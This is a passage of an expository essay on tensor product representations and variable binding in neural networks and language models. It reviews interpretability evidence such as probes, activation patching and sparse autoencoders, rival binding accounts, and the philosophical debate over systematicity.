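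The first method is the *additive analogy*, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". Sequences behave the same way. The vector for 2, 1, 7, minus the vector for 3, 1, 0, plus the vector for 3, 5, 0, is close to the vector for 2, 5, 7. The TPR formula predicts this for the same reason that the equation for QMZ and VMZ holds. In the formula, changing 1 to 5 in second position always adds W((f_5 − f_1) ⊗ r_2nd) to the vector. Zhang and McCoy computed this difference directly from the fitted vectors. Using it predicted the right sequence or sentence at least as often as the usual method, which requires running the network on two more inputs.

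The second method is the linear probe. To find the subject of a sentence, for example, one can undo W as well as possible, unbind the subject role and compare the result with every filler vector. All three steps are linear, so multiplying their matrices gives a probe that needs no training. For EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors for uses such as search, this probe found the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, a similar model, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%.

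The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. In the reversing network with gated recurrent units, the two kinds of probe were only 57% and 59% accurate on the first number. Yet the decoder was almost always right when given the fitted vectors, so a TPR can describe a code well even when a linear readout can't reliably extract everything from it.

The third method, *activation patching*, copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see which vectors affect its answer. Zhang and McCoy gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". Patching in a vector from the same prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They also used the fitted TPR to compute the change to the vector when one subject replaces another. Across layers and positions, the effects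 of the two procedures correlated above 0.999 in all three models tested.

The fourth is the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a vector by the few features active in it, out of a large set, and reconstructs the vector from them. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each pair of word and role, such as "linguist as subject". The table compares it with autoencoders they trained to have the same features. The scores are R², the share of the variation between vectors that a method reproduces, so 1 is perfect.

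| Model | Type | Fitted TPR | Autoencoder built from the TPR | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Text embedding | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.968 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Text embedding | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.987 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Text embedding | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.705 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.644 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.742 | 0.985 | 0.991 |

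These derivations show that the four methods are compatible with one underlying structure, but that structure need not be a TPR. Analogies, patches and features for individual pairs would work equally well if a network stored an unrelated vector for each word-role pair. The constructed probes come closer to testing the hypothesis, because they use the same filler vectors for subjects and objects. But with 82 words and three roles, the fitted TPRs had enough dimensions to memorize every pair separately, so the main evidence for systematic binding again comes from leaving pairs out of the fitting.

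When Zhang and McCoy withheld certain nouns from the subject or object role, the average R² for the three text-embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. In the recurrent networks, substitution accuracy for sequences with unfamiliar pairs ranged from 82% to 100%. They didn't report this test for language models.

The language models also have the largest gap between the first two scores in the table. An autoencoder starts from the vector it reconstructs and can adjust the strength of each feature to match it. The fitted TPR has to predict the vector from the words alone, so it is the stricter test. The fitted TPR leaves between 26% and 36% of the variation in the language models' period vectors unexplained, although the sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object. The fitted TPRs had enough dimensions to represent any contribution from each word in each role, so much of the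 unexplained variation probably depends on particular combinations of words, which a sum of separate bindings cannot express.

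## Evidence against the tensor product account and rival accounts of binding in language models

Fitted TPRs can replace the vectors of many trained networks, but researchers who examined similar networks in other ways have found codes that store symbols by magnitude, with numbered tags or in grids of cells. Some of these codes are TPRs with unusual roles. In others, much of the binding happens when the network compares several vectors, so a formula for a single vector doesn't capture it.

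### Storing order by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. They were testing the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis held for everything a network stores, each position in the sequence should have its own set of directions.

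The large networks had such directions. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 units, did not, but they still repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. In a GRU, gates control how much of each new input enters the state. In the large networks, the gates of different units closed sharply at different moments, so each group of units kept the symbol from one position. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

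Suppose the first letter enters at full size and the second at a tenth. With a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1), the string ab becomes

(1, 2) + 0.1 × (3, −1) = (1.3, 1.9).

This is closest to *a*, so the network outputs *a*. It then receives *a* as its next input and removes that letter's contribution, which leaves (0.3, −0.1), a small copy of *b*. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network peels off one layer at a time.

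No linear readout can identify the second letter in this code. Changing the first letter from a to b adds (2, −3), and changing the second adds (0.2, −0.3), a smaller step in the same direction. The codes for aa, ab, ba and bb therefore lie on one line in that order. The second letter alternates along the line, so no single threshold separates the codes ending in a from those ending in b.

To test the idea on real networks, the researchers learned a vector x for each symbol and a scale s for each position j, then edited the state h:

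new h = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new − x_old),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The table compares these edits with two that assume separate directions, either for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. It gives the percentage of edits that had the intended effect.

| Units | Directions for each position | Directions for each neighbouring pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
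| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the scale had to change by equal steps from one position to the next, success fell to 21%. Small size doesn't fully explain the onion code, because equally small networks that didn't receive their own output as input learned separate directions instead.

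### Does storage by size contradict the TPR account?

Zhang and McCoy reply that TPRs can describe codes like this one. Their LSTM trained to reverse sequences behaved like the reversing GRU described earlier. Linear probes found the first number only 66% of the time, yet its decoder produced 99.98% of sequences correctly from fitted TPRs.

The edit formula supports their reply. It treats the state as a sum of symbol vectors, each multiplied entry by entry by a scale vector for its position. Multiply-Add-Permute uses the same binding operation, so the sum is a fixed matrix times a TPR. If all units share the same scale, the role vectors have only one dimension. With the scale vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the formula gives registers, which may be why the edits also worked on large networks.

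Storage by size is therefore a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis but not to the TPR formula. It does rule out using a linear operation to look up an arbitrary position directly, which is the most useful property of a TPR with independent roles. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion code suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse, but not in arbitrary order.

However, the evidence in the reply has a gap. Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 units, whereas storage by size was the only solution found in networks with 48 and 64 units. The list-reversing networks that McCoy and colleagues fitted almost perfectly had states of 64 numbers, but their lists had at most six letters, and a close fit doesn't show whether the letters were stored at different scales.

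The 18% in the table for networks with 256 units is also weaker evidence against TPRs than it looks, because the test allowed only sets of directions at right angles to one another. Role vectors with a cosine of 0.6 would fail the test even though they permit exact unbinding.

### Binding by adding tags

Language models face a different problem from these small recurrent networks, because they keep a separate vector for every token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They propose that the model adds a *binding identifier*, or tag, to the vectors of each pair. Alice and France get tag 1, and Bob and Thailand get tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country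 whose tag matches Bob's.

They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries in LLaMA-30b. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

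The model also seemed to rely more on the tags than on word position. When the researchers altered its position signals so that the two names swapped places, its answers hardly changed. Tags also transferred between some tasks. On prompts with three people, where chance was about 33%, the task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%. For one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

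The example of Alice and Bob makes the contrast with multiplication clear. Let France be (1, 2), Thailand (3, −1), tag 1 (1, 0) and tag 2 (0.6, 0.8). (Real models use different tag vectors for names and for countries, but one set is enough here.) The tagged countries are

France + tag 1 = (2, 2) and Thailand + tag 2 = (3.6, −0.2).

As long as these vectors stay separate, the model can match each country to its tag. Their sum is (5.6, 1.8). If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the tagged vectors would be (4, −1) and (1.6, 2.8), which have the same sum. Summing outer products instead gives a different grid for each arrangement, with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8) for the first and rows (3.6, 0.8) and (0.2, 1.6) for the second. Only the multiplicative code therefore preserves the pairing when everything is summed into one vector.

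A transformer can avoid this limit because attention compares tags across tokens by multiplying them. If a linear attention head used tags as keys and countries as values, its memory would be exactly the first grid. One mechanism can therefore use both tags and tensor products.

Feng and Steinhardt's results still count against a purely multiplicative code within each token. Under addition, replacing tag 1 with tag 2 adds (−0.4, 0.8) to any country's vector. Under multiplication, the change depends on the country, with rows (−0.4, 0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6) for France and rows (−1.2, 2.4) and (0.4, −0.8) for Thailand. One average shift worked for all countries, as addition predicts. But if the country vectors share a large component, an average shift could also work reasonably well under multiplication. A TPR can also reproduce the additive code by giving each token one role for its content and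 another for its tag, though the outer product then contributes very little.

Additive tags cannot explain how a single vector holds several pairings. Trained decoders found such a case when they recovered who helped whom from the vectors for periods. *Slot Machines* (2026) also finds information about several entities at single tokens. Models below the frontier struggled with a task that probably requires one token to carry several bindings, but newer frontier models could do it. It is still an open question whether the newer models use something like a TPR for this.

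### Looking up a word by position, partner or pointer

Tags seem to record the order in which pairs appear, so a model could answer a question by finding the right place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works poorly in long lists. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using prompts in which one list said who loves what:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
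- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers ran the altered prompt, copied the vector at its last token, and put it into a run of the original prompt just before the model retrieved its answer. The answer should be "jam" if the vector encoded "second in the list", "ale" if it encoded "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it pointed directly to the word "pie".

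All three kinds of answer occurred. In lists of 20 groups, position dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the indicated position, so the positional signal was imprecise. The lookup by partner and the pointer were much more precise.

To test whether the pointer was the answer itself, already retrieved, the researchers changed "pie" to "cod" in the altered prompt, so that the word the vector pointed to was missing from the original. The model then didn't answer "cod". It did when they copied the vector from one layer later, so the earlier vector must have contained an instruction to find the word.

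They then built a formula that scores each group i in the list:

Y_i = w_P × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L × [i = i_L] + w_R × [i = i_R].

The three terms stand for position, partner and pointer, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups they indicate. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula scored 0.95 against one model's answers, on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. Using exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group an equal chance. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the full formula's score to 0.85.

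### A grid of people and relations

Most of these experiments concern one relation at a time. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examined longer texts with several relations for each person or object. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Numbering the people and relations in order of appearance puts Phoenix in cell (1, 1), Perm in (1, 2), Austin in (2, 1) and Berlin in (2, 2).

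In the middle layers of two models with 8 billion weights, between two and five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly from a city's vector. The vectors formed a rough grid when plotted along the best two directions. Disturbing the vectors along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

Dai and colleagues also asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" They suggest that the model takes the relation number from "Perm" and the person number from "Jose", then looks for the city in the cell with those two numbers. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one raised the score of the answer in the corresponding cell and lowered the score of the original answer.

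### Which lookups a TPR could reproduce

A TPR could store the information for each of these lookups. If the roles are places in the list and neighbouring places have similar vectors, self-addressing unbinding returns a blurred result like the positional signal. For lookup by partner, the roles would be the people. For the pointer, a TPR could, unusually, bind each item to its own vector. Unbinding with the vector for "pie" would then return "pie" if it was in the list and nothing if it wasn't. For the grid of cells, each role could be the product of a person vector and a relation vector.

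The way the models combine the lookups is harder to reproduce with tensor products. An outer product lets a system find the drink from the person as easily as the person from the drink, but the models mostly used the partner when the wanted word came last in its group and the pointer when it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to the direction of attention, which lets a model copy information from "Tim" forward to "tea" but not back. The lookups also affected each other. The partner's contribution grew when it indicated a group near the positional one and shrank when it indicated a group near the pointer's, which a fixed sum of separate lookups doesn't predict.

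### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. As Russin and colleagues recount, a speaker might know the 20 words and combine them by rule, or might have learned 100 separate sentences. We could find out which by examining the speaker's internal states, or by teaching the speaker a new name in one sentence and testing whether they understand it with other predicates. Researchers can do both with neural networks, and the two tests often give different results.

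COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether networks can turn English sentences into representations of their meaning when known words appear in new roles. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. Small transformers trained from scratch showed the same weakness in 2024. They failed on SCAN commands with a new word and on pattern swaps with symbols that had appeared only in copying tasks during training.

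McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations they encounter. They compare this with word2vec, which keeps a separate vector for each word in a lookup table. Training can make these vectors satisfy "king − man + woman ≈ queen", but the table itself doesn't enforce the pattern. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would not have come to fit. A network might likewise have compositional vectors for every pair except "hedgehog as object" if it never encountered that pair.

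The comparison is loose, because "hedgehog" is missing from only one role, and recurrent networks and transformers compute their vectors with weights that all words share. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are more complex than lookup tables and leave the test to future work. In their experiments, they withheld pairs only from the fitted TPRs.

Disorderly vectors can't be the only cause of poor generalization. The Differentiable Tree Machine gives every tree an exact TPR, even one with a new structure, yet it did badly on new structures when it had to learn its tree operations. Its codes were compositional by design, so the failure must have come from the learned processing. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem describes a similar failure, in which networks receive orderly inputs but cannot determine whether two items in a new pair are the same.

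The training data of large language models probably includes most common words in most roles, which leaves fewer new combinations for the models to get wrong. If Russin and colleagues are right that text prediction teaches networks to recombine familiar parts, that ability would help with the rest. Good performance by these models is therefore compatible with McCoy and colleagues' explanation but doesn't test it.

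### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Researchers could fit TPRs with one-dimensional roles to the 48- and 64-unit GRUs. If these networks encode order only by vector magnitude, the fits should be nearly as good as those with higher-dimensional roles. If higher-dimensional roles fit much better, the networks must also use direction to encode order.

The key measurement for tags is the remainder after subtracting the average shift between tag 1 and tag 2. If tags are bound by addition, the remainder should be noise. If they are bound by multiplication, it should differ between France and Thailand but stay the same for each country across many texts.

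The grid of cells allows a similar check. Average the vectors in each cell over many texts, so that differences between cities cancel, and compute

cell (1, 1) − cell (1, 2) − cell (2, 1) + cell (2, 2).

Suppose a model has a vector for each pairing of two people with two relations, both numbered 1 and 2. Adding the vectors for pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) and subtracting those for (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives zero if the model adds a person part and a relation part, but generally not if it multiplies them. For example, if person i has the vector (1, i) and relation j has the vector (1, j), their outer product has the entries 1, j, i and i × j. The middle two entries form an ordinary grid, but the last gives 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1. A plot of the best two directions could easily fail to show the i × j term.

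McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks fail on new combinations because of the encoder's code. Researchers could test this by training a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never the object, fitting a TPR to its vectors for those sentences, and using the fitted TPR to construct the vector for a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object. If the decoder succeeds with the constructed vector but fails with the encoder's own, the encoder's code causes the failure. If the two vectors closely match and the decoder fails with both, the network has learned a compositional code that its decoder cannot fully use.

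## Whether tensor products explain systematic thought

*Systematicity* is the property that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Designers can easily build a network that handles both thoughts, but it is harder to explain why a mind that can have one can always have the other. Philosophers have argued since 1988 about the explanation and whether TPRs contribute to it.

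### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. You could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two sentences have the same parts, so anyone who understands one already has what they need to understand the other. They conclude that thoughts must have parts too.

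They call a model of the mind *Classical* if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations must contain simpler ones, called *constituents*. The constituents and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Second, its processes must respond to that arrangement. For example, a Classical machine might have a rule that writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The same rule takes it from A&B to A and from C&D to C. A network could instead have a node for A&B connected to a node for A. But the node for A&B has no part that means A, so this connection gives us no reason to expect one from C&D to C. Spreading each node over many units doesn't help, because the activity of a single unit still doesn't mean A.

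Fodor and Pylyshyn also require the constituents to be physically real and to cause the system's behaviour. They accept that a network could meet all these conditions, but argue that it would then be a Classical machine made of units. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) present this as a dilemma for Smolensky. If networks cannot account for systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of the mind. If they account for it with processes that respond to constituents, they only show how to implement a Classical theory.

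Some critics rejected the challenge because they doubted that thought is systematic at all. *Systematicity redux* (2009), by Brian McLaughlin, defends the premise against them. Smolensky accepted the premise and tried to escape the dilemma.

### Smolensky's reply

In a 1987 reply, Smolensky took the features of a cup of coffee and subtracted those of an empty cup. The remainder represents coffee as it appears in a cup, with features such as hot liquid touching china. Coffee in a can would leave a different remainder. Constituents that vary like this don't help much with systematicity, which seems to require the same representation of John in both thoughts.

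TPRs can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If the relation and its two arguments each have a role, the vector for John is the same whether he is the lover or the loved, and exchanging John and Mary turns the code for one thought into the code for the other, in the same units. The matrices for car, cdr and swapping are also sensitive to structure, since they move whatever occupies a role. Smolensky therefore claims that TPRs have constituents, which are the vectors that are added together.

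Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argues that the exact laws of intuitive thought apply only to the activities of units, in order to avoid the charge of mere implementation. Symbolic rules approximate such thought, much as Newton's laws approximate the behavior of a world that obeys quantum mechanics.

One of Smolensky's examples is a network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represent features of the circuit, and others represent combinations of features that the laws of physics allow. If the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the answer that follows from Ohm's law. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many of the laws as it can, and if it has too little time, it makes more mistakes. Ohm's law therefore describes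 the network's behaviour in ideal conditions, although the network doesn't store the law as an explicit rule.

Smolensky counts a network as implementing a symbolic program only if the program is a complete and exact account of the network at some higher level of description. The circuit network doesn't meet this standard, but some networks that use TPRs come very close. With linearly independent roles, the network that turned passive sentences into their meanings follows a symbolic rule exactly for every tree within its depth limit. The rule doesn't cover blended inputs, such as half of "cats" plus half of "dogs", which the network turns into blended outputs. Apart from such cases, the tensor product formula alone gives no reason to call symbolic descriptions approximate. That claim has to rest on other features of networks, such as nonlinear units, overlapping role vectors and noise.

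In a commentary published with Smolensky's article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick doubts that exactness is the right test, since the brain may not exactly follow any formal model, whether of units or of symbols. He thinks it matters more which level of description provides the most useful generalizations. In another commentary, Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton question why implementation should count as a defeat for connectionism. They argue that it would be a great victory if a symbol processor turned out to emerge from a network.

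### Can part of a sum cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection is that the vectors added to form a sum aren't actually present in it. By contrast, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". Tetzlaff (2006) defends the Classical view in the dissertation *Bee-ing There* and states the general principle that a constituent must be present whenever the whole is. In the running example, the four units for the string ab have the activities 2.8, 2.4, 1.4 and −0.8. The binding of a to the first position is the grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), but no units in the network have those activities. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that if the binding isn't present, it can't cause anything.

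In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that constituents need not be present in this sense. A code has *functional compositionality* if general, reliable procedures can build the code of a whole from its parts and recover the parts from it. One such code represents strings as products of prime numbers. If a is 1 and b is 3, the string ab becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and ba becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorizing 54 recovers both letters, although neither 1 nor 3 appears among its digits. TPRs with linearly independent roles are functionally compositional too.

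But a system can have a code like this and never use its structure. Russin and colleagues argue similarly that a compositional analysis of a language explains how people understand it only if they actually use a compositional system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, raises this objection to Smolensky's later view that vectors encode Classical trees, whose structure explains thought "acausally". He regards this as an attempt to get the benefits of trees without having any in the system.

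TPRs are easier to defend than prime-number encodings because a network can operate on their structure directly, as it does with the swapping matrix. The network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition that processes respond to structure, even if it fails their condition that the constituents be physically present.

Sound waves show how something can have effects while mixed with other things. When two notes sound together, the air pressure at any point is a single number at each moment, with no separate part for each note. A tuning fork still starts to vibrate if its own note is in the mixture. Likewise, a network that unbinds the first position responds to a and is unaffected by b. A Classicist could reply that only the air pressure has effects and that the notes are just our description of it. But by that standard, only the voltages in a computer have effects, and its symbols cause nothing.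 Fodor and Pylyshyn can't accept this, because they hold that causes are real at many levels, from atoms to galaxies.

### One vector, many sums

The comparison with sound doesn't determine which vectors in a sum are the constituents. As Tetzlaff points out, there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum. The grid for ab, with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8), is the sum of (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) and (3, −1) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8). With one-hot roles, it is also the sum of (2.8, 1.4) ⊗ (1, 0) and (2.4, −0.8) ⊗ (0, 1). The four activities alone give no reason to prefer either description.

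The same activities can have different constituents in two networks, because each network's weights determine how it unbinds them. Unbinding the first position with (1, −0.75) gives (1, 2), the vector for a, while unbinding it with (1, 0) gives (2.8, 1.4).

The codes for other strings narrow the choice further. Under the one-hot description, the first filler is (2.8, 1.4) in ab but (1.6, 3.2) in aa, although both strings start with a. Suppose we require each letter to have one filler vector and each position to have one role vector in all the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. Subtracting the code for bb from the code for ab leaves

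(f_a − f_b) ⊗ r_1,

which has rows (−2, 0) and (3, 0). A nonzero outer product determines both of its factors except for their scale, so r_1 must be a multiple of (1, 0). Similarly, r_2 must be a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). The only freedom left is to multiply all the role vectors by some number and divide all the filler vectors by it. A single vector is ambiguous, but a systematic code for many structures is not, once the role scheme is fixed.

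A Classicist may find it odd that the constituents of one state depend on other states that the network isn't in, since the word "John" on a page doesn't seem to depend on other sentences. But being a physical part isn't enough to make something a constituent. "Cat" is part of "catalogue" and "hn lo" is part of "John loves Mary", yet neither is a constituent, because the rules for reading English don't treat them as units. Both accounts therefore need to refer to how a system uses its codes. The Classical account still has the advantage that its constituents occupy separate places, where anyone who knows the rules can find them.

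### Does either theory guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin have another objection, which applies even if TPRs have real constituents. Hadley describes it as an argument from *nomological necessity*, or necessity by natural law. If it is a law that thought is systematic, a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic. Showing that someone can build a systematic network isn't enough, because the same materials can make an unsystematic one. Hadley adds that if the argument defeats Smolensky's system, it probably defeats every other connectionist system of the time.

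Counting weights makes this objection quite strong. With 100-dimensional fillers and three roles, the code for loves(John, Mary) has 300 numbers, so a matrix that turns one such code into another has 300 × 300 = 90,000 weights. A matrix that moves all fillers between roles in the same way, without changing them, needs only nine numbers to specify it, one for each pair of an old role and a new one. Nearly all other matrices would distort the fillers or treat John differently from Mary. The TPR therefore guarantees that the network can represent both loves(John, Mary) and loves(Mary, John), but not that it can process both.

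A designer can restrict the network to the systematic matrices, as the Differentiable Tree Machine is restricted to car, cdr and cons. But then the explanation of systematicity depends on that restriction, and a Classicist will say that the designer has built in a symbol system. Training might also produce such matrices, but the failures of trained networks on new combinations show that it often doesn't.

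Tetzlaff argues that Classical systems, by contrast, are systematic unless someone deliberately prevents it. But the derivation moves from a process that can put Andy in the first slot of "_ loves _" and Betty in the second to one that can put them in the other way round. This step requires the extra assumption that each slot accepts both names. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same assumption when they suppose that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that noun phrases can go on either side of the verb. A symbolic grammar could instead have one category for lovers and another for the loved, similar to the way English distinguishes "he" from "him". Such a grammar would have constituents and rules that respond to them, but it wouldn't be systematic.

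The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concludes that neither Classicists nor connectionists explain systematicity, and compares their dispute with one in astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could reproduce this only by adding an assumption that tied their motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows from their orbits lying inside the Earth's. Classicists and connectionists both need an added assumption, as Ptolemy did. Classicists have to assume that the two slots accept the same words, and connectionists have to assume that the weights treat all fillers alike.

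Aizawa's criticism seems right about guarantees, but one of the two additions may be more demanding than the other. A grammar with one category of noun phrase is simpler than a grammar with two, so a learner that prefers short grammars would tend to be systematic. A network needs a comparable preference for the nine-number matrices. Sharing weights between fillers would provide it, but an ordinary network with 90,000 separate weights has no such preference built in.

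By the mid-1990s the debate had reached a stalemate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), by Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, lists several networks that their designers or supporters thought met the challenge, but finds it generally unclear whether they do. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, by Eric Lormand, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's and van Gelder's counterexamples.

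### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

McCoy and colleagues returned to the debate in 2026 with evidence from trained networks. They distinguish three positions:

- **Eliminativism:** the success of neural networks allows theories of the mind to do without symbols. Symbolic theories may give a rough description of thought, but they misdescribe the processes behind it.
- **Implementationalism:** a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.
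- **Limitivism:** networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but in practice they realize them only approximately.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the position Smolensky took in 1988. Under their definition, eliminativists can accept symbolic theories as rough approximations, so they differ from limitivists partly in degree. Smolensky defines eliminativism more strictly, as the view that symbolic accounts have no systematic relation to what the network does. A network that closely fits a TPR is strong evidence against Smolensky's version but weaker evidence against McCoy and colleagues' version.

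Limitivism also needs a definite limit to be testable. The circuit network's answers obey Ohm's law in the limit of well-posed problems and unlimited time. Gradient Symbolic Computation has proofs for the limit of strong penalties on blends and slow cooling. For language models, McCoy and colleagues leave the choice of limit open, suggesting unlimited training, network size or numerical precision, among other options. What limitivism predicts depends on this choice. If the limit is network size, for instance, larger models should deviate less from their best-fitting TPRs.

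McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations from symbolic structure may also be useful, by helping a network combine strict rules with the fuzzier, statistical patterns of language. If so, better models might not come closer to a symbol system, which would be evidence against the view that the deviations come from limited size or training.

### What edits to network vectors add

Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that the parts of a sum can't cause anything. Researchers can now test this claim by editing single bindings, and in GPT-OSS such edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time. Many philosophers hold that one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second, and by that standard the bindings are causes.

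The researchers computed the changes for each edit from one set of filler and role vectors, and the same set predicted the effects of edits on many different sentences. A Classicist can object that each edit changed thousands of activities, and that "the binding of *polite* to the subject" is just a name for the difference between two whole vectors. This is a fair description of a single edit. But even if the binding is only a name for a difference, that difference recurs regularly, and an explanation of systematicity needs this regularity.

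Successful edits don't rule out the possibility that a network uses an unrelated vector for every pair of word and role. The fits that left out some pairs are better evidence against this, but they show systematic codes only for combinations that appeared in the networks' training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn, however, asked why a mind that can think one thought must be able to think a related one.

McCoy and colleagues see the failed edits as support for limitivism, because a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. But an edit can also fail because the fitted vectors are slightly wrong or the role scheme doesn't match the network's own, which would make an exactly symbolic network seem only approximately symbolic. Researchers could test for this by improving the fits and seeing whether the failures disappear.

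The edits also don't show where the structure came from. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on training data produced by symbolic systems. Language models learn from human writing and computer code, and the networks trained on letter lists learned from examples that a program generated by rule. An implementationalist could therefore argue that human minds are Classical and that language models have copied the structure of what those minds produce. An eliminativist could reply that the structure is in the language itself, and that people learn it from there just as networks do. Evidence from language models doesn't settle this, partly because they receive orders of magnitude more language than a child does. McCoy and colleagues allow that learning from as little language as a child receives might require some built-in disposition towards symbols.

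Animals without language offer a different kind of evidence, because they can't have copied their systematicity from text. Tetzlaff argues that honeybees, with about 960,000 neurons, are systematic in how they navigate, and that this supports a Classical account of their minds. Some of the evidence comes from shortcuts: a bee that knows the way from C to A and from A to B may be able to fly directly from C to B, over ground it has never crossed. The calculation needs no symbols, since the direct route is the vector sum of the two known routes. But the bee also has to remember which route connects which places, so it still needs some way to bind routes to places.
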